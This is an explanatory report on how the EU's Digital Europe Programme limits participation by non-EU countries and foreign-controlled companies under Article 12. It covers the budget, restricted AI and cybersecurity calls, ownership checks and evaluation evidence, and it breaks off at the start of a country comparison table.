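# Limits on non-EU participation in the EU's Digital Europe Programme

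## What the programme funds and what Article 12 allows

The Digital Europe Programme is the European Union's fund for putting digital technology to use. It runs from 2021 to 2027 and pays for supercomputers, AI test sites, cybersecurity centres, semiconductor facilities and training. It also helps companies and public offices adopt these technologies. The European Parliament and the Council created it through *Regulation (EU) 2021/694* (2021). Organisations from outside the EU can join parts of the programme. Their access depends on whether their country has signed an agreement to take part, and on Article 12 of the regulation, which lets the European Commission close some calls for funding on security grounds or attach conditions to them.

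The programme pays for deployment rather than research. The regulation's recitals (the numbered reasons before its articles) describe supercomputing, cybersecurity and AI as "sufficiently mature to move beyond the research phase". Horizon Europe, the EU's separate research programme, covers the earlier stages. Under the Commission's original *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), Horizon Europe would develop and pilot new technology, while Digital Europe would use existing or tested technology to build capacity on a large scale. By the time of the Commission's interim evaluation, *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), the programme had helped pay for JUPITER, the first EU supercomputer to pass one quintillion calculations a second, and for more than 150 hubs where smaller firms can try out digital tools. An organisation that cannot enter a Digital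 Europe call therefore tends to lose a role in building or running something, rather than the research funding it would lose if excluded from Horizon Europe.

The programme's budget is divided among "specific objectives" (SOs). In 2021 there were five, totalling EUR 7.588 billion. The Chips Act, the EU's 2023 semiconductor law, added a sixth and raised the total to EUR 8.168 billion, which the Commission rounds down to EUR 8.16 billion in its evaluation. The right-hand column below follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/694* (2023), the version that incorporates the Chips Act. The split between objectives is indicative in both years.

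| Specific objective | 2021 (EUR million) | After the Chips Act, 2023 (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|
| SO1 High performance computing | 2,226.9 | 2,019.9 |
| SO2 Artificial intelligence | 2,062.0 | 1,664.0 |
| SO3 Cybersecurity and trust | 1,649.6 | 1,399.6 |
| SO4 Advanced digital skills | 577.3 | 507.3 |
| SO5 Deployment and interoperability | 1,072.2 | 1,002.2 |
| SO6 Semiconductors | – | 1,575.0 |
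| Total | 7,588.0 | 8,168.0 |

Only EUR 580 million of the semiconductor money was new to the programme. The other EUR 995 million came from the five older objectives, and the largest share of that, EUR 398 million, came from AI.

The regulation lets the Commission close calls but does not close any itself. The Commission can do so in a work programme, which lists the calls for a given period and the rules for each. For AI, skills and deployment, the Commission adopts the work programme after consulting a committee of member-state representatives. Specialised bodies with their own work programmes handle much of the rest. According to the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026), about EUR 1.3 billion of the EUR 3.2 billion left for those years goes to the main work programme. The remainder goes to the EU's joint undertakings for supercomputing and chips and to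 its cybersecurity competence centre.

### Who can take part

Under Article 18, an organisation may generally apply if it is based in a member state, an overseas territory linked to one, or an associated country. An associated country is a third country, meaning one outside the EU, that has an agreement to take part in this particular programme. Bodies created under EU law may also apply, as may international organisations that are headquartered in a member state or draw most of their members from the EU. Organisations from non-associated countries may join specific actions only where the programme cannot meet its objectives without them, and they normally pay their own costs. Individuals can receive grants only under the skills objective.

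Article 18(4) also lets the Commission limit a call under any objective to organisations based in member states, or in member states and chosen other countries, regardless of who owns them. The Commission may do this for security reasons or because the action bears directly on the EU's strategic autonomy. Any limit on an associated country has to respect that country's agreement with the EU.

Article 10 sets out four routes to association:

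- Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the "EEA EFTA countries", come in through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), which ties them to the EU's single market.
- Countries that are candidates or potential candidates for EU membership come in under their existing framework agreements with the EU.
- Countries covered by the European Neighbourhood Policy have a similar route.
- Any other country needs a specific agreement. It must strike a fair balance between what the country pays and what it gains, fix the calculation of its contribution, protect the EU's financial interests, and give the country no power of decision over the programme.

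Even then, a country has no right to join. In its *Questions and Answers* on the programme, the Commission says that it decides whether to associate a country, in light of the programme's scope and objectives.

Besides the three EEA EFTA countries and Switzerland, the associated countries are Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Türkiye and Ukraine. The Commission listed these nine as of January 2025, and the March 2026 version of its work programme keeps the same list. The Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI) reported in its *Status update* (2025) that an agreement signed on 10 November 2025 associates Switzerland retroactively from 1 January 2025.

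Most of these associations are partial. According to the European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in the Digital Europe Programme* (2024), all nine candidate and potential candidate countries have access only to SO1, SO2, SO4 and SO5, which excludes cybersecurity (SO3) and semiconductors (SO6). Swiss organisations are excluded from the same two areas, according to SERI's *Digital Europe Programme* page. Ten of the thirteen associated countries therefore have no access to cybersecurity funding under their agreements, however the Commission applies Article 12.

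The United Kingdom is a non-associated third country in this programme. It has been associated to Horizon Europe since January 2024, but association to one EU programme does not carry over to another. According to the UK Research Office (UKRO), which advises British institutions on EU funding, British organisations can normally join a Digital Europe project as associated partners, without EU funding, or as subcontractors. Some calls exclude them from these roles too.

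Israel is not associated either. The change history in the European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in the Digital Europe Programme* (2023) records "Israel removed" for April 2023, with no reason given. Israel must therefore have appeared in some capacity on the first list, from November 2021. It is not on the July 2024 list, the latest official one, or on the Commission's January 2025 list of associated countries.

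Article 11 covers looser forms of cooperation. The EU may work with associated countries, other third countries and international organisations, particularly in the Western Balkans, the Black Sea region and the Mediterranean. The programme pays the costs only if Article 18 allows it. Article 12 also applies to cooperation on supercomputing, AI, cybersecurity and semiconductors, but not to cooperation on skills or general deployment.

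### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

The first four paragraphs of Article 12 apply to every participant, European or not. Under paragraph 1, projects must follow EU and national security rules, especially those on classified information. A project can handle such information outside the EU only if the EU has a security agreement with the country concerned. Paragraph 2 provides for applicants to assess the security issues in their own proposals. Paragraph 3 provides for the Commission, or the body running the call, to review proposals that raise such issues. Paragraph 4 applies the Commission's internal rules for protecting classified information.

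Paragraph 5, as enacted in 2021, allows the Commission to declare two groups ineligible for some or all cybersecurity actions, for "duly justified security reasons": organisations based in associated countries, and organisations based in the EU but controlled from a third country. Once the Commission uses this power, an applicant must be based in a member state and controlled by member states or their nationals.

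Under paragraph 6, the same two groups may take part in supercomputing and AI calls, and since 2023 in semiconductor calls, if they meet requirements that protect the essential security interests of the EU and its member states and keep classified information safe. The Commission must set out those requirements in the work programme, so applicants can know them in advance.

A software company registered in Dublin with an American parent is an EU company under Article 18 and can apply for ordinary calls. It is ineligible for calls under Article 12(5), even if it employs many people in Ireland. It can apply for calls under Article 12(6) if it meets the conditions and goes through the Commission's ownership check. The Commission is mainly concerned that a foreign government could use its own laws to obtain European data through such a subsidiary.

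The 2021 version of paragraph 5 added little to the exclusion of ten associated countries, which lack access to cybersecurity funding anyway. In practice, it mainly affected foreign-owned companies inside the EU.

Under paragraph 7, the Commission may run security checks and may suspend, reduce or end funding at any time for an action that does not comply.

Read literally, paragraph 5 would also exclude Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, because they are associated countries and it admits only organisations based in member states and under member-state control. In its work programme, the Commission instead gives the three countries "a status equivalent to that of the Member States". The legal basis is the EEA Agreement. In a decision dated September 2021 and published in 2024, the EEA Joint Committee (2024) extended cooperation under that agreement to the programme's regulation. Paragraph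 5 does admit organisations "deemed to be established" in member states, which may offer some support in the text for equal treatment, but the regulation does not define the phrase. Equal treatment seems to rest more on the EEA Agreement and the Commission's practice than on the wording of Article 12. It may also be incomplete, since SERI describes EEA countries' access to the cybersecurity and semiconductor areas as limited.

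In recital 63, the lawmakers expected that security reasons might require the Commission to exclude foreign-controlled organisations from cybersecurity calls, but that it would exclude them from supercomputing and AI calls only "in exceptional cases". In every area, the reasons should be proportionate, and the Commission should justify them by the risk of letting such organisations in. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not bind by themselves. This one contemplates exclusion from supercomputing and AI calls, while paragraph 6 provides only for conditions. One way to reconcile the two is to treat an applicant that cannot meet the conditions as excluded in effect. On that reading, the stricter the conditions in an AI call, the more the Commission should have to show that the case is exceptional.

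### How the rules have changed since 2018

The power to close cybersecurity calls predates the regulation, appearing in a revised draft of October 2018, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). That draft's summary of changes to Article 12 lists only new numbering and an adjustment to paragraph 1, so the power very probably dates from the Commission's text of June 2018. The Council made a substantive change to Article 11, extending its security condition to cooperation on supercomputing and AI at the request of several national delegations.

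The final law extended the security rules on participation in two ways. Parliament and Council brought supercomputing and AI within those rules by adding paragraph 6, which the October 2018 draft lacked. They also added Article 10(2), under which association to the programme does not exempt a country from paragraph 5. But they put limits on the Commission as well. "Security reasons" became "duly justified security reasons", and recital 63 added references to proportionality and exceptional cases, which do not appear in the corresponding recital of the Commission's proposal. Restrictions on associated countries under Article 18 now had to comply with those countries' agreements.

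The Chips Act made a narrower change in 2023, extending Articles 11(2) and 12(6) to semiconductors but leaving Articles 12(5) and 18 as they were. Regulation 2025/38, the Cyber Solidarity Act, then amended the programme's regulation again, according to the Spanish consolidated text, the European Union's *Reglamento (UE) 2021/694* (2025). Anyone checking the rules for a cybersecurity call should therefore use a current version, not the 2021 original.

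The version consolidated on 23 December 2025 does alter Article 12. It incorporates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), a law designed to steer more of the EU budget towards defence, which replaced paragraph 5 and made three changes:

- The Commission may now exclude the same two groups from actions on technologies with "dual-use potential", meaning both civilian and military uses, under any specific objective.
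- It may extend the restriction to the use of whatever the project builds, as well as to participation in the project.
- Restrictions must be proportionate and apply "only where strictly necessary", which moves the idea of proportionality from a recital into the binding text.

The amending law did not touch paragraph 6 or Article 18.

Associated countries have the most to lose from the new paragraph 5. Until December 2025 the Commission could use it only in cybersecurity, where most of them already had no access. It can now also close supercomputing, AI, skills and deployment calls to them if the technology has dual-use potential, and under Article 10(2) association does not protect them. The programme's regulation does not define dual-use potential. A good deal of AI and supercomputing could plausibly qualify, especially as the amending law added very large AI computing sites to SO1 and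 linked them to defence in its recitals. In the general rules of its work programme, as amended in March 2026, the Commission still invokes paragraph 5 only for cybersecurity topics.

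## Which calls are restricted and the reasons given

In its main work programme for 2025–2027, the European Commission applies Article 12 to thirteen topics. It closes three cybersecurity topics under paragraph 5 and attaches conditions to ten AI topics under paragraph 6. A separate cybersecurity programme contains more closed calls. The Commission also bars suppliers the EU considers high-risk from all of these topics and seventeen others.

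### Cybersecurity calls

The three closed topics in the main programme are worth about EUR 45 million. The largest, at EUR 36 million, is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies on call to help governments through major cyberattacks. Another EUR 8.1 million pays for a platform where manufacturers will report security flaws in their products, including flaws they have not yet fixed. The rest goes to the Commission's Cyber Situation and Analysis Centre, which monitors threats.

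Far more money goes through the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), an EU body that runs its own calls. The ECCC's *Digital Europe Cybersecurity Work Programme 2025-2027* (2025) has a budget of about EUR 390 million, of which EUR 381 million is for fifteen topics, such as AI-based security tools, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and "cyber hubs" that detect attacks.

The ECCC is inconsistent about how many of these calls are closed. In a footnote, it limits all of them to organisations based in and controlled from member states. Elsewhere it says that paragraph 5 may apply to some calls, "depending on the topic". Past practice supports the footnote. DEP4ALL, an EU-funded project that helps applicants, reports in *Restricted Calls and Other Security Issues in Digital Europe Programme (DEP)* (2025) that every cybersecurity call up to May 2025 fell under paragraph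 5. If that continues, closed cybersecurity calls will be worth up to EUR 426 million, about four times the value of the AI calls with conditions.

Some of these calls may open later. The Cyber Solidarity Act allows exceptions to paragraph 5 for the Cybersecurity Reserve and the cyber hubs, depending partly on whether EU-controlled companies can supply what is needed. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is surveying the market for the Reserve, and the ECCC is surveying it for the hubs. The restriction stays until they finish. The European Commission still describes ENISA's survey as under way in the March 2026 version of its work programme. Meanwhile, public buyers may in exceptional cases let an EU-controlled contractor use foreign subcontractors under strict security conditions. The Commission justifies this by the need for enough expertise and geographical coverage.

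### AI calls

The table lists the ten AI topics under paragraph 6, with the budget the restriction covers and the main risk the European Commission names for each.

| Topic | Restricted budget (EUR million) | Main risk named |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic data infrastructure | 22.5 | Exposure of personal health data |
| Generative AI for public administration | 21.0 | Access to confidential government information; disruption of public services |
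| Testing facilities for AI products | 16.0 | Access to companies' data and algorithms before launch |
| AI in medical imaging | 14.4 | Exposure of patient data; attacks on hospitals |
| Cloud-edge services | 9.0 | More points of entry for attackers in telecom networks |
| Manufacturing data space | 9.0 | Exposure of data from industries critical to national security |
| AI image screening in medical centres | 9.0 | Exposure of patient data; attacks on hospitals |
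| Collaboration platform for connected vehicles | 3.5 | Leaks of sensitive technology; interrupted supply of chips and software |
| Secretariat of the connected-vehicle alliance | 1.0 | Access to companies' strategic plans and security flaws |
| Checking the "virtual human twins" platform | 0.9 | Access to hospital systems and other critical infrastructure |
| Total | 106.3 | |

Cloud-edge services process data close to the user, often at a telecom operator's site, instead of in a distant data centre. Virtual human twins are computer models of a patient's body or organs.

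In May 2025, DEP4ALL counted only seven such topics. Its list omits the testing facilities and the two connected-vehicle topics. The current text on the testing facilities, including the restriction, comes from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026). The vehicle topics are not among that amendment's changes, so the Commission probably added them in its October 2025 amendment.

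Restrictions can apply to only part of a topic, so its title is not a reliable guide to what is restricted. In public administration, the conditions apply to the EUR 21 million for pilot projects but not to the EUR 1.8 million for sharing lessons from them. For virtual human twins, they apply to a EUR 0.9 million contract to check the platform, while a EUR 7.2 million incubator for developers has no Article 12 restriction. DEP4ALL's list includes the incubator because the list gives the title of the whole topic.

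In some of these topics, the European Commission also restricts which technology participants can use. The pilots in public administration must use AI models developed by European companies or laboratories. Medical centres must buy any cloud services or algorithms for the screening project from European providers. The new testing facilities must reserve their services for innovators headquartered in eligible countries. An American company therefore could not test its products there, even if its European subsidiary had met the security conditions and helped to run the facility.

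### Supercomputing and chips

The EU's joint undertakings for supercomputing (EuroHPC) and chips set the restrictions for their own calls. The figures above therefore leave out EUR 820.2 million for EuroHPC and EUR 713.6 million for chips, together almost half of the money left for 2025–2027. Any conditions under paragraph 6 are in the relevant joint undertaking's work programme and call documents.

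Supercomputing projects extend beyond the EU. In its interim evaluation, the European Commission lists "antennas" in six non-EU countries, including Switzerland and the UK. These give national AI communities remote access to EU supercomputers.

The main work programme contains little semiconductor funding. Its largest item is EUR 61.7 million for the Chips Fund, which invests in small semiconductor companies through the European Investment Fund. The European Commission lists no Article 12 restriction for it.

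### High-risk suppliers

Appendix 4 of the main work programme contains a different kind of restriction, which bars "high-risk suppliers" of mobile network equipment and any company they own or control. The European Commission bases it on Article 136 of the Financial Regulation (the EU's general budget rules), which allows special conditions for projects that affect the EU's strategic assets and interests. To identify the suppliers, the Commission refers to two 2023 documents on 5G security. One of them, a Commission communication, names the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

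When assessing a supplier, the Commission considers how likely a foreign government is to interfere with it. It looks at who owns the company, how closely the company is linked to that government, and whether the country has an aggressive cyber or intelligence policy. It also considers the company's security practices and any risks that member states or other countries have identified.

A high-risk supplier cannot take any role in a project, whether as a grant recipient, an unfunded participant, an in-kind contributor, a subcontractor or a recipient of money that the project passes on. Appendix 4 also requires any 5G or 6G equipment and related technology to follow the Commission's security guidance and be free of foreign security rules that could disrupt the project. The body running the call can grant exceptions case by case.

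Appendix 4 covers 30 topics in the main programme. These include 25 of the 29 topics in the AI chapter, all 13 topics under Article 12, and topics outside the scope of paragraph 6, such as the EU's digital identity system. The ECCC applies the same rules to all its cybersecurity actions.

Article 12 and Appendix 4 can lead to opposite results for the same company. Under Article 12(5), foreign control is enough to exclude an applicant, whether the owner is Canadian or Chinese. Under Appendix 4, a Canadian-owned company can take part unless the EU has assessed it as high-risk, but a Huawei subsidiary in Germany cannot. Appendix 4 therefore excludes far fewer companies, but it covers more topics. It is also harder to avoid, because it allows only for a possible exception, while Article 12(6) lets foreign-controlled companies offer security guarantees.

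### The Commission's argument

The main argument for the Article 12 restrictions concerns foreign surveillance law. The European Commission sets it out in its work programme in roughly these steps:

1. A government outside the EU can use its surveillance laws to demand data from companies under its jurisdiction.
2. That jurisdiction may extend to their subsidiaries in the EU.
3. A subsidiary may then have to choose between its parent's national law and EU law, which may forbid the transfer.
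4. The people, companies or public bodies concerned may never find out, and so cannot block the transfer or defend their rights in court.

The Commission accepts that EU-owned companies can receive such demands too, for example if they have an office in the foreign country. But it considers the conflict more serious when a company's headquarters are abroad.

The Commission also wants to stop sensitive technology from leaking, especially to countries that use civilian research for military purposes, and to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. In the connected-vehicle project, for example, it worries that a foreign government could cut off chips or software. The ECCC similarly says that dependence in cybersecurity can give outsiders undue influence over important industries and essential services.

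These concerns match the European Economic Security Strategy of June 2023, which the Commission cites as a basis for the restrictions. The strategy covers four kinds of risk: fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, technology leaks, and the use of economic dependence to exert pressure. The Commission also links the work programme to "tech sovereignty", one of its political priorities since 2024. Sovereignty is a broader aim than security. For example, a rule requiring hospitals to buy from European cloud providers may protect patient data, but it also creates customers for European companies.

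Article 12 restricts participation according to who controls a company, which is a workable but imprecise proxy for the company's exposure to foreign law. The surveillance argument depends instead on where the company has its headquarters and offices. For example, a French-owned company with a large American branch passes the ownership test, although American authorities may be able to demand its data.

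The general reason for closing the cybersecurity calls is weaker still. The European Commission says it applies paragraph 5 to them because of "serious concerns" about certain suppliers of mobile network equipment. But Appendix 4 already excludes those suppliers, and the concern does not explain why a Swiss-owned or Japanese-owned security company should be excluded as well. The reasons for individual topics are stronger. For example, a list of unpatched flaws in widely used products would be valuable to any intelligence service, so the Commission has good grounds for limiting who can see it.

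### Close partners with recognised data protection

The surveillance argument is harder to apply to countries whose data protection the EU has approved. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the Commission can decide that a country protects personal data adequately, which allows the data to flow there without further safeguards. It has adopted such decisions for countries including Switzerland, the UK and Israel. The assessment before each decision must include the country's rules on government access to personal data. It seems inconsistent to approve a country's limits on surveillance for one purpose and then treat all its companies as a surveillance risk for another.

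The best reply is that adequacy decisions cover only personal data. They do not protect industrial secrets, details of software flaws or confidential government files, or address export bans and interrupted supplies. This reply is good for the cybersecurity, vehicle and manufacturing topics but less convincing for the four health topics, where the Commission is largely concerned with patient data. Those four account for EUR 46.8 million, or 44 percent of the restricted AI budget.

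Paragraph 6 allows the Commission to treat close partners differently. An associated country can answer a Commission questionnaire and, if the Commission is satisfied, become eligible for the restricted AI calls. A foreign-owned company in the EU can offer guarantees. In either assessment, the Commission could reasonably give weight to an adequacy decision, at least where personal data is the main concern. Paragraph 5 has no equivalent procedure, so it excludes companies from close allies and rivals alike.

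### Whether ten AI topics are still exceptional

In recital 63, the lawmakers expected exclusions from AI calls only in exceptional cases. The ten restricted topics make up about a third of the 29 in the AI chapter. They account for 16 percent of its EUR 672.3 million budget, a share that is low mainly because the chapter includes EUR 272.2 million for digital innovation hubs and EUR 120 million for a computer model of the Earth. In the part of the chapter on putting AI into use, restrictions are the norm and apply to EUR 61.3 million of the EUR 87.3 million budget, or 70 percent.

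In the Commission's defence, the recital limits exclusions, but all ten topics carry only conditions. The Commission gives reasons for each topic and has left some parts open, such as the incubator for virtual human twins and a EUR 17 million project to test virtual worlds. This suggests that it considers topics one by one.

This defence of the restrictions is sound only if a reasonable number of foreign-controlled applicants can meet the conditions in practice. The reasons are also less specific than they first appear, because for many topics the Commission repeats nearly the same sentence about foreign laws or pressure that could force companies to disclose data, without naming the countries. It also treats similar cases differently. The secretariat of the connected-vehicle alliance falls under Article 12(6) because it may handle sensitive information. The secretariat of the EU's alliance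 on processors and semiconductors falls only under Appendix 4, although some of that alliance's working groups discuss defence and security.

The Commission may also have created a basis for stricter rules. When explaining the restrictions on the testing facilities and the public administration pilots, it says that AI is a dual-use item. It cites the EU's 2009 export-control regulation, which the EU replaced in 2021 and which defined dual-use items in general terms without naming AI. It also cites the 2019 regulation on screening foreign investment, which names AI as something governments may consider. These laws support treating AI as sensitive, but they only weakly support calling all AI dual-use. If the Commission keeps that view, it could use the amended paragraph 5 to close AI calls completely.

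### After 2027

The European Commission has proposed that a new European Competitiveness Fund provide most EU digital funding in the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission's interim evaluation, published in December 2025, describes a "digital window" within the fund that would help move research results into use more quickly. Horizon Europe would remain a separate programme with close links to the fund. The fund was still a proposal when the evaluation was published, and it needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

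Article 12 is part of the current programme's regulation, so it will not automatically apply to the new fund. Whether foreign-controlled companies and associated countries can participate will depend on the rules lawmakers adopt for the fund.

The current restrictions will last well beyond 2027. The European Commission plans to sign contracts for the last calls, including those for cloud-edge services and AI testing facilities, in late 2027, and these projects can run for three years. An EU company under foreign control must show that, for at least four years after the project ends, no foreign export restrictions will keep the results from member states. For a three-year project under these calls, that means until about the end of 2034.

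## How an applicant's ownership is checked

Every organisation that wants to join a call restricted under Article 12 must show who controls it, unless it is a public body. The procedure, called the ownership control assessment, starts with a declaration in the application and ends before anyone signs a grant agreement. The Central Validation Service, part of the European Research Executive Agency, prepares the assessment for the European Commission. The body awarding the grant then makes the final decision.

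### What counts as control

Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over an organisation, directly or through other companies, in law or in fact. An owner who never uses that influence still has control. *Ownership control assessment* (Tsocheva, 2023) lists the kinds of decision that matter, including appointing senior managers, setting budgets, making investments and approving business plans. It was a tutorial for applicants to the European Defence Fund, which uses the same guidance on control as Digital Europe.

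Applicants have to describe four kinds of influence:

- Shareholdings, including every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and special rights such as a veto over share sales.
- Governance, meaning who sits on the decision-making bodies, who appoints them and what majorities they need.
- Commercial links that give a customer or supplier as much power as a shareholder, such as a vital long-term supply contract combined with structural ties.
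- Financial links, such as loans that would let a lender win concessions on strategic matters.

The Central Validation Service traces ownership through every layer of companies to the ultimate owners, who are always individuals or public bodies. The nationality of these owners determines the result, regardless of the nationality of board members. For example, an American who owns a French company through an Irish holding company still controls the French company.

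The 5% figure is a threshold for disclosure, not for control. Suppose a Japanese investor holds 30% of a Dutch start-up. If the Dutch shareholders can approve the budget and other strategic decisions without the investor's consent, the start-up probably passes. If they need that consent, Tsocheva treats this as joint control and the start-up fails. Venture capital funds often ask for such vetoes, so a company can fail even if its founders hold most of the shares.

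### The declaration and the documents

Applicants fill in EU Grants' *Ownership Control Declaration* (2023), a form that several EU programmes share. On it, an applicant declares that it is controlled by an ineligible country or an entity from one, that it is not, or that nothing has changed since its last assessment. A false declaration can lead to rejection, termination of the grant and administrative sanctions. The project coordinator submits all the declarations with the proposal. According to DEP4ALL, the Commission may refuse to consider the proposal if one is missing.

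Applicants submit the supporting documents after evaluators have approved the proposal. The template request in the European Commission's *OCA Messages* (2022) gives them five days to upload them. They must provide a chart of the whole ownership chain, proof of all shareholdings, the company's statutes and any shareholders' agreements. They must also send the minutes of the last three shareholder meetings and identity documents for ultimate owners with a stake of at least 5%. Every intermediate company with a stake of 5% or more must provide the same information. A company that has already declared foreign control does not go through this assessment.

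Public bodies with validated public status in the EU's register of participants do not have to submit the declaration or the documents, because the Central Validation Service treats them as controlled by their own country.

### Replacement or guarantee

In calls under Article 12(5), if the Commission finds that an ineligible country, company or person controls an applicant, the other partners must replace the applicant or divide its tasks among themselves. If they can't do either or find another acceptable solution, the Commission rejects the whole proposal. This gives partners a reason to leave companies with complicated ownership out of their proposals.

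Under Article 12(6), the company can offer a guarantee instead. The Commission sets out the conditions in Appendix 3 of its work programme. The company must show that its owner's control will not limit its ability to finish the project and that no ineligible country or company will gain access to sensitive information. The results must stay with the company, free from foreign control, during the project and for a set period afterwards. Staff need national security clearance where appropriate, and the four-year rule on export restrictions applies.

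The company describes its measures on the guarantee form and sends it to the authorities of the country where it is based. An official there must sign the form and explain why the measures are good enough. The Commission then assesses the guarantee and can reject it even if the national authorities have approved it. DEP4ALL advises companies to start preparing while still writing the proposal.

A company that fails the test for control can still take part on the basis of a guarantee. This is possible because the guarantee is largely about how the owner will behave, which is not part of the test.

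### A US-owned firm under both rules

A hypothetical software firm in Munich, wholly owned by an American parent, wants to join a project to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, under a EUR 30 million topic in the Digital Europe Programme's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity Ecosystem* (2025). This call falls under Article 12(5). Because the parent can appoint the firm's managers, the firm must declare foreign control, and it cannot offer a guarantee. It cannot join the project, even as a subcontractor or an unfunded partner.

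If the firm wrongly declared that it was not under foreign control, the error would probably be discovered after the evaluation. Under the call's timetable, applicants were to hear the results in January or February 2026 and sign grants in June or July. The other partners would have to find a replacement in those few months or risk losing the project.

The same firm also applies to help build the manufacturing data space, one of the restricted AI topics. It again declares foreign control, but this time it can offer a guarantee. It might store project data on servers that its parent's staff cannot access, keep the encryption keys in Germany and obtain a written commitment that the results will stay with the Munich firm. If the German authorities approve these measures and the Commission accepts them, the firm can take part.

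The condition on access to data would be the hardest to meet, because a parent company's promise does not override the foreign surveillance laws that worry the Commission. Technical measures that prevent the parent from obtaining the data are therefore more convincing than contractual ones.

### Companies in associated countries

An associated country must pass the Commission's questionnaire before its organisations can join calls under Article 12(6). DEP4ALL says simply that these calls are open to all associated countries, but Appendix 3 and the Digital Europe Programme call document both require a positive assessment of the country's answers. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are exempt.

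Only companies based in an eligible country can offer a guarantee, so a guarantee cannot make up for a country's lack of clearance. A Serbian company, for example, could not join a restricted AI call until the Commission had cleared Serbia. After that, an American-owned company in Belgrade could offer a guarantee, which the Serbian authorities would have to approve.

Clearance should also help companies with owners from the cleared country. As Appendix 3 is worded, a Serbian-owned company would then count as controlled from an eligible country and need no guarantee, whether it was based in Serbia or the EU. The call document is less clear on this point and could mean that companies in associated countries need a guarantee as well.

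### When a foreign company buys a partner

Participants must stay eligible for the whole project, according to DEP4ALL's *Eligibility of Participants in Digital Europe Programme (DEP)* (2025). If a company from an ineligible country buys a partner, the project must immediately notify the body that awarded the grant. The partner cannot claim costs incurred from the date it loses eligibility, and the awarding body may end its participation. For example, if an American company bought a German partner halfway through a three-year cybersecurity project, the partner could claim costs only for the first 18 months.

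Under Article 12(6), a guarantee could in principle keep the partner eligible after a takeover, because foreign control alone does not exclude the partner. DEP4ALL does not say whether the partner can still claim costs while the authorities consider the guarantee. Any organisation that joins a project later must go through the same check as the original partners.

### Small grants passed on by projects

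The restrictions also cover organisations that never deal with the Commission directly. CYSSDE, a project with Digital Europe cybersecurity funding, passes on grants of up to EUR 200,000 for testing the security of computer systems. Its third call, which closed in April 2026, offered EUR 2.353 million for up to 12 projects. In its guidance for applicants, CYSSDE excludes Turkish organisations, citing Article 12(5). It also excludes any EU-registered company wholly owned by a Swiss company.

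Removing the Article 12(5) restriction would help only the Swiss-owned company, since Türkiye's association does not cover cybersecurity anyway.

CYSSDE also forbids subcontractors from outside the EU and bars non-EU team members from handling clients' test data. But grant recipients are allowed to buy automated testing tools developed outside the EU, so a non-EU company may be able to sell software to a project it cannot join. This is a weakness if the software sends information about security flaws back to its maker.

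### Evidence from the interim evaluation

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) covers November 2021 to December 2024. It draws on a study by the consultancies Technopolis Group and Ramboll, which ran five surveys with 1,756 participants and conducted more than 100 interviews. The evidence also includes 789 responses to a public consultation, six focus groups and three case studies.

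The security restrictions had an impact in 7% of cases, according to the Commission. Within that group, 48% of beneficiaries reported a medium or large effect on their ability to work with long-standing partners, and 43% on their ability to work with new ones. About a third said the restrictions affected the resources they needed to prepare applications. They complained mainly about delays, especially while waiting for support from member states. The Commission also says that ownership checks sometimes lead partners to drop out.

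The percentages for partnerships are based on a small group. The Commission does not give the number of respondents alongside them, but if all 1,756 survey participants had answered the question, 7% would be about 123, and 48% of those would be 59. The real numbers must be lower, because the surveys also covered unsuccessful applicants, users of the funded services and other groups. The consultants' final report puts the share of affected cases at 6% rather than 7%, which makes little difference.

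A survey of beneficiaries also leaves out organisations that the Commission excluded and those that saw the restriction and never applied, which are the ones most likely to have suffered. The 7% therefore measures the effect only on organisations that received funding, and the effect on everyone who might have taken part is probably larger.

*Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026) cites internal Commission records showing that the restrictions affected 15 to 20 grants and five or six procurement contracts. Member states issued 57 guarantees for grants and four or five for procurement, and rejected none.

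The count of affected grants probably covers only cases in which foreign control became an issue. It cannot include every project that went through an ownership check, because 171 cybersecurity proposals had succeeded by January 2025 and every cybersecurity call had been under Article 12(5).

The 57 approvals are good evidence that foreign-owned companies can meet the conditions of Article 12(6). This supports the Commission's claim that it is setting conditions for AI calls rather than closing them. But the absence of rejections does not mean every company would succeed, because companies that expected a refusal may not have asked for approval, and others may have left their projects while waiting.

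### Attempts to speed up approvals

The checks can delay a project by several months. Simmonds and colleagues attribute the delays to the time it takes to collect evidence and national approvals, and to companies' reluctance to share confidential information. The template request for documents allows five days, but the EU's Financial Regulation sets no specific time limit for gathering the evidence.

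Applicants to Digital Europe have to obtain the national authority's approval of their guarantee themselves. In Horizon Europe, the applicant submits only its own guarantee, and the body awarding the grant contacts the authority. The Fit for Future Platform, an expert group that advised the Commission on simplifying EU law, proposed in its 2023 opinion on Digital Europe that the programme adopt the Horizon Europe model.

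The Commission has responded mainly with training and workshops for member-state representatives, national contact points and national security experts. Simmonds and colleagues also found that the process had become more efficient and that the Commission's digital department had taken a leading role in coordinating it. In its evaluation, the Commission does not report adopting the Horizon Europe model.

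Training can prevent mistakes in the forms, but it does not oblige a ministry to answer. Under the Horizon Europe model, companies would not have to find the right authority themselves, which would help small firms most. The process would not necessarily be faster, since the same authority would still have to approve the guarantee. Simmonds and colleagues recommend clear deadlines for everyone involved, including applicants, which would address the delays more directly. Participants in a workshop for the study also wanted the Commission to publish the required documents and expected timelines in advance, and to stop minor changes, such as a partner's new legal name, from triggering a full assessment.

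## Access, complaints and AI cooperation for Switzerland, the UK and Israel

Switzerland, the UK and Israel are all associated to Horizon Europe, but only Switzerland is associated to the Digital Europe Programme. Swiss organisations can therefore apply for the restricted AI calls, while British and Israeli ones cannot.

| | Switzerland | United Kingdom | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
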